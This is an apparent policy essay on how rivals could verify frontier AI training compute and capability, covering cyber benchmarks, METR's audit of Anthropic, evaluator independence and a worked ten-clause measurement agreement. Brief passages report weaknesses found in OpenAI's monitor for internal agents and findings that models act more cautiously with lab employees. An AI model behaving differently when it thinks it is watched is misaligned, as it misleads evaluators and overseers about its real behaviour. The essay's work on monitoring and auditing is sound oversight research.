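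Moonshot could dispute parts of this. The testers stopped each attempt on the network at 100 million tokens, which penalises a model that writes at length. Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would have about a 15 percent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. The testers estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which they acknowledged made the estimate less certain.

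The comparison with American models is even harder for Moonshot to check. In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that the American models averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench, but that the testers did not name the models. The testers also used versions of the American models that had some safeguards switched off and that the public can't use. A Chinese laboratory could download Kimi K3 and repeat the test on it, but could not repeat the test on the American models.

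Moonshot's next model, from October, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network.

### Chinese figures for American models

Chinese developers have also published comparisons. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, just ahead of 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the Mythos figure dated from that model's launch. A 0.7-point lead means little unless both models had the same scaffold and budget, because changing only the prompt shifted GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by much more.

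Chinese institutes also test American models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk assessment of leading models from both countries, and found that none had crossed its "red lines" for severe danger. The assessment applied the same thresholds to every model, which makes it more useful to a negotiator than the figures developers publish at launch. But Chinese testers generally have to use American companies' most advanced models through those companies' services, with the safeguards on. CAISI, by contrast, can download the parameters of many leading Chinese models and run them on its own servers without needing permission.

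### One protocol in several countries

Government institutes on good terms with each other have also found it hard to get matching results. The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. For the network's first joint test, American, British and Singaporean institutes all examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it made up details that were not in a text it had been given. Small differences in method and in how each institute set up the model changed the results.

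Later exercises added more countries and languages. In 2025 the members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability. They had to translate tasks and decide how to grade the answers, and the automated graders sometimes disagreed with the human checkers. The members treated these exercises mainly as a way to improve their methods, so no institute had anything to lose when its figures differed from another's.

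According to NIST, the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science and has published a list of key practices and open questions. China was not one of the ten founding members. Anyone hoping to use the network as a channel between Washington and Beijing would first need to check whether China has since taken part in any of its tests.

### What an opponent could reproduce

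ExploitBench offers the best evidence so far that rivals can agree on how capable a model is. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent, plus or minus 0.9, and the joint British and American assessment scored it at 24 percent. Z.ai had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, but it reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, so GLM-5.2 must have scored below 27.2 percent. Both government figures are consistent with that. Japan's AI safety institute then tested GLM-5.3, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that the institute also found more than twice the predecessor's ability to develop attacks.

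Little was at stake in the agreement, since Z.ai was advertising a high score and no limit applied to it. But some features of the test would also help in a dispute. Anyone can download the model and the tasks. A program can check whether an attack worked, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's judgment about refusals. A tester who reports a success can hand over the attack, and the developer can run it on the same version of V8.

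Rivals would still need to agree on the details of each test. For example, Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 in 16-bit and 8-bit versions, and CAISI chose the 8-bit one because Z.ai appears to serve it to customers. An agreement would have to identify the exact version, preferably by a hash of its parameters, and specify the prompt, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts. The testers should also keep full transcripts so that the other side can see whether the model failed at the task or ran out of tokens.

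They would also need to agree on how large a difference between scores to tolerate. If the two scores for GLM-5.2 each had a standard error of 0.9 points, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 2.5 points only about one time in 20. The actual gap was about 2.6, even though CAISI took part in both assessments. Under a 22 percent limit, GLM-5.2 would have complied in only one of the assessments. The parties could estimate beforehand how much scores normally vary by having each laboratory test the same old open-weight model several times.

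A test with public tasks is easy to repeat, but developers can train their models for it. A private test such as PortBench makes that harder, but outsiders can't easily repeat it. Sealed tasks, like the sealed texts proposed for measuring loss, would work here if each side contributed some of them and the operator published them after the test.

Chinese developers have so far tended to claim more capability for their models than CAISI could find. If an agreement limited capability, the rival would be the one looking for a high score. Both sides could confirm an ability by replaying a successful attempt, but a low score might mean only that the tester had missed an ability. The parties would therefore have to agree beforehand on how hard a tester must try before they accept a low score.

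## Evaluators and auditors admitted by one company at a time

Rivals can test only the models that a developer releases or agrees to share. Somebody has to look at a company's internal data to learn how fast it is improving the models it keeps private. In 2026 American developers began letting outsiders do this, but each company chose its own examiner and decided what the examiner could see and publish.

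### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR made the most thorough of these examinations between August 12 and October 29, 2026, after Anthropic invited it to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people.

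METR's team saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. It also held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. It therefore relied on records Anthropic had produced, and a suspicious rival would not regard those records as verification.

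For its main estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline. It then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
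| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

From this and other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The confidence interval gives an uncertainty factor of √(2.8/1.5), or about 1.4, close to what the State Department claimed for CORRTEX. But it covers only the error in each model's score, and as with the Soviet tests, the baseline is a bigger problem. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. METR also considered the possibility that the company's earlier scores were too low, which would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. If an agreement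 had limited every developer to 1.5 times its earlier rate, Anthropic would have broken it according to the first analysis and complied according to the last.

Some of the other evidence was weaker still. In informal polls, staff voted by emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR gave this little weight because a researcher can set up experiments 12 times as fast and still have to wait for a training run. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration was a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus on it.

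### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

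Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers go faster. This concern is plausible, and it would apply to almost any evidence detailed enough to convince a competitor. When the chair of the British House of Commons business committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined on December 4 to provide the unredacted report. Its head of UK and Ireland wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

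Anthropic risked little by agreeing. The finding supported Amodei's argument that AI was speeding up its own development, and investors about to buy shares in an AI company were unlikely to be put off by news that its products were improving quickly.

A rival may have more reason to worry about a check that METR never finished. METR and Anthropic had planned to measure how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would be the most important thing to check under a cap on research compute. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Nothing suggests that the result would have been embarrassing, but a company that can cancel a check after it has begun could cancel the ones that are going badly.

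METR also disclosed its own conflicts of interest. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### METR's criticism of the company's risk reports

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risk that its models would automate research and development. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but called the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that reflected Anthropic's planned corrections.

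In the public version of its next report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was not false, but outsiders without the private version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

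METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a personal post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). She read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

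Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

These reviews are probably the best reason for a competitor to trust METR. The Health Effects Institute earned credibility in a similar way, by announcing an error that had favoured its regulator. But the reviews show only that METR will criticise Anthropic when it sees a problem, and Anthropic largely controls what METR sees.

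### Desks, badges and the right to publish

In September, Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in which every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making any slowdown verifiable. According to Ough, Anthropic promised the evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings, including what access they had been refused, without editorial control. The company could still redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but it could not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable. Altman and Musk expressed support within hours.

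On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the METR team has six people, who get company hardware and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants evaluators to be independent, and its definition of independence rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate.

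Independence can be social as well as financial. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticise their friends (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). But he also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. An auditor who keeps their distance from staff may therefore learn too little to be useful.

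The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is already too close to AI companies. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, and the bank can't remove them. METR has authority only as long as Anthropic allows it. This seems a stronger objection than the one about friendships, because it would apply even to an evaluator who had never met anyone at the company.

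The access also creates a technical problem, because evaluators who work through employee-like accounts may see more cautious behavior than other users do. In August, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce reported that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI laboratories.

An outside evaluator also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried but failed to reach internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and if it held detailed internal data from all five, one successful attack could expose them all.

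Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators have much to verify yet. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is less of a problem for compute, which can be measured in units.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

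OpenAI has also given METR access. Together with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, METR spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found weaknesses in it as it stood in July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

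The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Each account could be partly right. A company that admits an evaluator still needs rules about what its staff may disclose, and an employee can break them while trying to help. But an evaluator depends heavily on employees to explain the data and mention what is missing from it. After three dismissals, staff who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Rivals would know this and could reasonably trust the next evaluation of OpenAI a little less.

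### An auditor by December 31

In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and NVIDIA. The accord set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies agreed to in December:

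| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

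The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. If an auditor started on December 31 and took as long as METR did at Anthropic, it would finish on March 19, almost seven weeks after the board committee was supposed to meet. METR also focused on just two questions.

The accord obliges all six companies at the same time, so none has to admit an outsider while its rivals refuse. But a company can fulfil the commitment by signing a contract. Two companies could hire auditors who look at different things, use different definitions and publish nothing that allows a comparison. Chinese developers are not part of the accord.

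### How OpenAI's money affected FrontierMath

An evaluator can lose credibility because of who paid for its work, even if the work is honest. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. At the time, leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent.

Epoch disclosed that same day that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and no evidence emerged that it did train on them.

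In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10 percent. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a smaller set of problems, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI cheated. But a competitor comparing the two figures could not rule out that OpenAI had an advantage from having seen the answers.

Epoch began to state publicly who had funded the problems and who could see them. It also prepared a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If these are as hard as the rest, a model that can really solve 25 percent of the problems should solve 12 or 13 of the 50. The chance that it solves five or fewer is only about 0.7 percent, so a score that low would suggest that knowledge of the other solutions had helped it on the other problems.

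METR's position differs because no company pays it. But an evaluator can't test frontier models without access to them, so access gives a company as much leverage as payment would. A company can use either to influence which questions the measurer asks and when it publishes, without changing the results.

### Who should choose and pay the examiner

One remedy is to license the examiners. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one of them. The government would set the results it wanted and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to deliver them. The risk of losing its licence would give a regulator a reason not to be too lenient, but companies could still choose the most lenient one. The government would also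 need a standard for judging the regulators, and Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit.

With pooled funding, an evaluator no longer depends on a single client. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. The frontier companies would fund it and volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort and now runs an AI company, objects that this would put the measurement "inside the institutions being measured" (Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). He wants CAISI to publish evaluations whose methods anyone can examine.

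Taylor's objection is strongest when all the members would benefit from lenient testing, as they might before a product launch. It is weaker under a binding limit, because each member would want the others to be tested strictly. The Health Effects Institute's model, in which a regulator provides half the funding, offers some protection in both situations. But even a well-funded body could not measure much if companies chose which models to submit.

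A third party could also assign the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some of the plants, the researchers changed the rules as follows:

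1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the random assignment contributed. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of a chimney's emissions than one of a training run. And Gujarat had plenty of auditors to choose from, while few organisations can examine a frontier AI company. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would make qualified auditors even scarcer.

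None of these remedies shows a rival how thorough an audit was. To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), published in January, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads a nonprofit that promotes such audits. At level 1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2, which requires deeper access and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The highest level, intended to be good enough for international treaties, is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor.

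METR probably received more access at Anthropic than level 1 involves, but its work falls far short of the top level because Anthropic supplied the data and could refuse requests. Competitors under the same government might accept something in between if a company that deceived its auditor faced heavy penalties. The United States and China would need the highest level, which would depend on much of the verification equipment that engineers have yet to build.

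## The terms of a measurement agreement, worked through

Suppose two companies, North and South, are based in the same country and want neutral measurers to determine, for every large model, whether the training run exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP and whether the model reached a stated level of capability. Their draft agreement has ten clauses.

### What the companies would measure

**1. Compute.** *The companies count every arithmetic operation their chips perform for a model, including recomputation, reinforcement learning, abandoned branches, private synthetic data and private teacher models. A run that continues from an earlier model's parameters inherits that model's total.*

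This clause settles the counting rules before the result is known, which prevents an argument about them afterward. In the earlier example, the broadest rules gave a total three times as large as the narrowest rules did for the same training run. North and South choose broad rules because they leave fewer loopholes. The inheritance rule stops a company from splitting a run of 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations into two runs that are each under the limit. One drawback is that the broad rules count recomputation, so a company short of memory, which has to recompute more, gets a smaller model under the same limit.

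**2. Capability.** *A model reaches the level if it completes more than half of 200 sealed programming and research tasks, each of which takes a skilled person about 40 hours. The measurers test the most capable version the company has, including versions it uses only internally.*

Without this clause, a company could choose an easy benchmark or submit a weak version of its model. The two teams need separate sets of tasks, and confirmation requires a third, so people would have to spend 24,000 hours, or about 12 working years, just to establish how long the tasks take.

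### Who measures, and who pays

**3. Appointments.** *Each company names one measuring team. A neutral chair supervises both teams and names an umpire before the first measurement.*

If North alone chose the measurers, South could reject any bad result as North's. Commercial arbitrators have a well-tested way to fill the neutral position. An appointing authority sends both sides the same list of names. Each side strikes out the people it objects to and ranks the rest, and the authority appoints the person with the best combined rank. With seven candidates and two strikes each, at least three always remain:

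| Candidate | North's rank | South's rank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Struck out | 1 | – |
| B | 1 | Struck out | – |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| E | Struck out | 4 | – |
| F | 3 | Struck out | – |
| G | 5 | 5 | 10 |

C gets the job, although neither company ranked C first. The companies must name the appointing authority when they sign, or they will have the same argument about who draws up the list. They also need a deadline, after which the authority treats every name on an unreturned list as acceptable, so that neither company can block the process by doing nothing. If they worry about tactical ranking, the authority can draw lots among the remaining names.

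**4. Funding.** *Each company pays half the cost of the full term into an account that the chair controls, before the first measurement.*

Neither company can then stop a check that is going badly by refusing to pay for it. Anthropic was able to drop METR's check of its compute allocation midway, whatever its reason.

### Trial jobs of known size

**5. Trial.** *Before the limit takes effect, each company runs eight jobs of about 10²⁴ FLOP on the clusters it uses for training. The chair knows the exact number of operations, and the teams do not.*

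The trial is meant to catch a biased method. If a method overestimated compute by 25 percent, its readings for a legal run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would centre on the limit of 10²⁷, and half would exceed it. Once the trial has revealed the bias, the team can divide the method's readings by 1.25.

A single trial job would not be enough, because a method with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, as defined for the nuclear tests, could easily give a reading 25 percent too high by chance. The average of eight readings should be within about 10 percent of the true value. The eight jobs together use less than 1 percent of the compute that the limit allows for one run. The jobs have to resemble real training, or the correction could be as misleading as the Nevada curve was.

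### Two estimates and an umpire

**6. Methods.** *One team estimates compute from the number of chips, their running time and their measured utilisation. The other re-runs random parts of the training and calculates the total from the model and data. The result is the geometric mean of the two estimates.*

Using two methods protects against a fault that affects only one. Take a run with a true value of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and suppose each method has an uncertainty factor of 1.3. In 95 percent of cases, an estimate will then fall between 6.2 × 10²⁶ and 10.4 × 10²⁶. Averaging two independent estimates divides the standard deviation of the error by √2, which reduces the uncertainty factor to 1.3^(1/√2), or about 1.2. The error formula from the nuclear tests gives the chance of a false accusation:

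| How the teams measure the run | Chance that the result exceeds 10²⁷ |
|---|---|
| One estimate | 4.8% |
| Mean of two independent estimates | 0.9% |
| Mean of two estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 2.7% |
| Mean of two independent estimates, one with an uncorrected 25 percent bias | 12% |
| Mean of two independent estimates, one with an uncertainty factor of 2 | 12% |

Averaging helps a lot when the methods are independent and about equally good. If both teams rely on the same company log, their estimates share its errors and averaging helps less. Averaging a good method with a poor one can be worse than using the good one alone, so the chair should reject any method that performs badly in the trial.

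**7. Tolerance and umpire.** *If the larger estimate is more than 1.3 times the smaller, the umpire also measures the run, and the middle result of the three stands.*

This prevents a deadlock when the teams disagree. Here are three possible outcomes for the same run, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, so that the limit is 10:

| Hardware estimate | Re-run estimate | Ratio | Umpire's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
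| 8.9 | 7.4 | 1.20 | Not needed | 8.1 |
| 10.3 | 7.6 | 1.36 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 11.0 | 9.3 | 1.18 | Not needed | 10.1 |

In the last case, the teams agree and the result is still wrong. If two estimates have independent errors of the same size, the gap between them is unrelated to the error in their average. The chance of a false accusation therefore stays at 0.9 percent even when the teams agree closely. It is about 1.5 percent when they call an umpire who is no more accurate than they are.

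A narrower tolerance would make cheating harder but keep the umpire busy:

| Tolerance | Honest measurements that go to the umpire | How far a company could lower the mean by falsifying the data for one method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 61% | 5% |
| 1.3 | 17% | 12% |
| 1.45 | 5% | 17% |

The last column assumes that the two estimates would otherwise have been equal.

The capability test needs another rule because a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. If either team scores the model above 50 percent, the other team repeats that procedure on the 200 tasks kept for confirmation. A model that can solve 45 percent of such tasks has about a 15 percent chance of scoring above 50 percent with at least one team, but only a 1.2 percent chance of doing so both then and in the repeat. A model that can solve 55 percent fails the confirmation about 8 percent of the time.

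### What the chair publishes, and what follows

**8. Publication.** *The chair publishes "below", "above" or "unresolved", says whether the umpire took part, and publishes a hash of the full report. A compute result between 10²⁷ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ is unresolved.*

Publishing only the category protects trade secrets. A competitor could calculate from a figure of 10²⁷ FLOP that the run took about 700 million H100 hours at 40 percent utilisation, or $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. But outsiders can't check the category without the underlying report, a problem the chemical weapons inspectors also faced after Salisbury. The hash at least lets a court or regulator that opens the report check that nobody has changed it.

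The unresolved band prevents a company from losing a product over a difference smaller than the measurement error. For the mean of two estimates, the chances are:

| True compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Below | Unresolved | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | 1% | About 0.001% |
| 10 | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| 12 | 3% | 47% | 50% |
| 14 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

**9. Repeats.** *A company may ask for one repeat within 14 days. An unresolved result leads to one automatically. The chair averages the new estimates with the old ones.*

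Averaging stops a company from repeating the measurement until it gets a number it likes. A developer that used 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP has a 16 percent chance of a "below" result. If it could measure three times and keep the lowest result, the chance would be 40 percent. Averaging also helps honest companies. In the third case above, a second pair of estimates averaging 8 × 10²⁶ would bring the combined result down to 9 × 10²⁶.

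**10. Consequences.** *The company stops training and using a model for six months if its compute is above the limit, and forfeits a deposit. If the model reaches the capability level, the company stops using it for research until it passes safety tests named in the agreement. While a result is unresolved, the company may not release the model, for at most 30 days.*

Without this clause, a company could accept the result as true and carry on. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The consequence tied to the capability measurement applies even when the training run is under the compute limit, because better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less compute.

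If exceeding the limit would earn a company $500 million, a deposit of about $530 million deters a run of 1.4 × 10²⁷, which the teams catch 95 percent of the time. For a run of 1.2 × 10²⁷, which they catch half the time, the deposit would have to be $1 billion. The other company stays bound as long as the violator accepts the penalty, so neither can leave the agreement just by successfully accusing the other.

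### How long a result stays valid

A count of operations remains correct until the company trains the model further. A capability result goes out of date sooner, as testers find better prompts and tools and the company builds a successor. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. If a company's models follow that trend, the time until one reaches the limit is

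t = 4 months × log₂(limit / current task length)

If task length doubles every four months, a company whose best model manages 10-hour tasks will reach a 40-hour limit in eight months. A company at 20 hours will reach it in four months, and one at 30 hours in about seven weeks. METR spent eleven weeks on its study at Anthropic, and task length would grow by 55 percent in that time. A team working at that pace could still be testing the 30-hour model when its successor crossed the limit.

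Each certificate should therefore cover one model, identified by a hash, and expire after four months or as soon as the company trains the model further. The formula can set the date for the next test, but the trend may change.

The compute limit goes out of date as well. The companies could agree at the start that it will fall to 5 × 10²⁶ after a year. A run of 8 × 10²⁶ would be allowed in the first year and prohibited in the second, so they need to specify that the limit on the day a run starts applies to the whole run. This schedule avoids a new negotiation every year, but it relies on an early guess about how fast training methods will improve.

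### Whether competitors may sign

Clause 10 may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But they normally condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons for them, and Felstead argues that they could treat a coordinated pause the same way.

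Even under the more lenient test, safety might not count as a justification. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, when an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead also points out that the commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause work are evidence of an agreement between competitors. The companies would risk triple damages.

Under antitrust law, an agreement to measure is probably safer than an agreement to limit. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) thinks a private agreement to restrain innovation is unlikely to work, partly because companies would choose the pace that maximised their profits. He prefers a standards body, possibly with government members. Courts have long tolerated such bodies, whose members may agree not to use products that the body finds unsafe. But courts have intervened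 when competitors abused the process. For example, makers of steel electrical conduit got their people to vote against plastic conduit in a fire-safety association, regardless of its merits. North and South's neutral chair would therefore be useful legally as well as technically.

Felstead considers separate contracts with a common auditor easier to defend than a contract between competitors. But in the scheme he discusses, one developer's failed test can also stop others from working on similar models. Under North and South's draft, a failed test stops only the developer that failed it. Lawfare suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to public models because they feared antitrust scrutiny.

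In September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down, although the companies had not signed anything. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied on press reports and the executives' public statements, and treated Amodei's call for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

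### What the authorities have offered

American companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines in late 2024, as Just Security notes. The agencies asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) responded by requesting a safe harbour for work on AI safety. The guidelines were still being revised in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

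Officials have been wary of an antitrust exemption. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the question. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, did not expect to need a waiver, noting that airlines already share sensitive safety information. That precedent supports sharing measurements, but it doesn't help much with an agreed limit, because airlines don't agree to reduce their flights.

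In November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. North and South could ask for one, but a letter would not stop consumers or state governments from suing.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would go further by letting companies exchange information about serious AI risks and agree to limit training or release. Before limiting either, they would have to notify the Justice Department of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The attorney general could still seek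 an injunction if the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk.

The draft agreement matches this bill's scope fairly well, since the bill covers AI that improves itself dangerously. But the companies would have to explain how a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP reduces that risk. The bill's protection for exchanging information also excludes cost data, and a precise compute figure is close to a cost figure, which is another reason to publish only the category.

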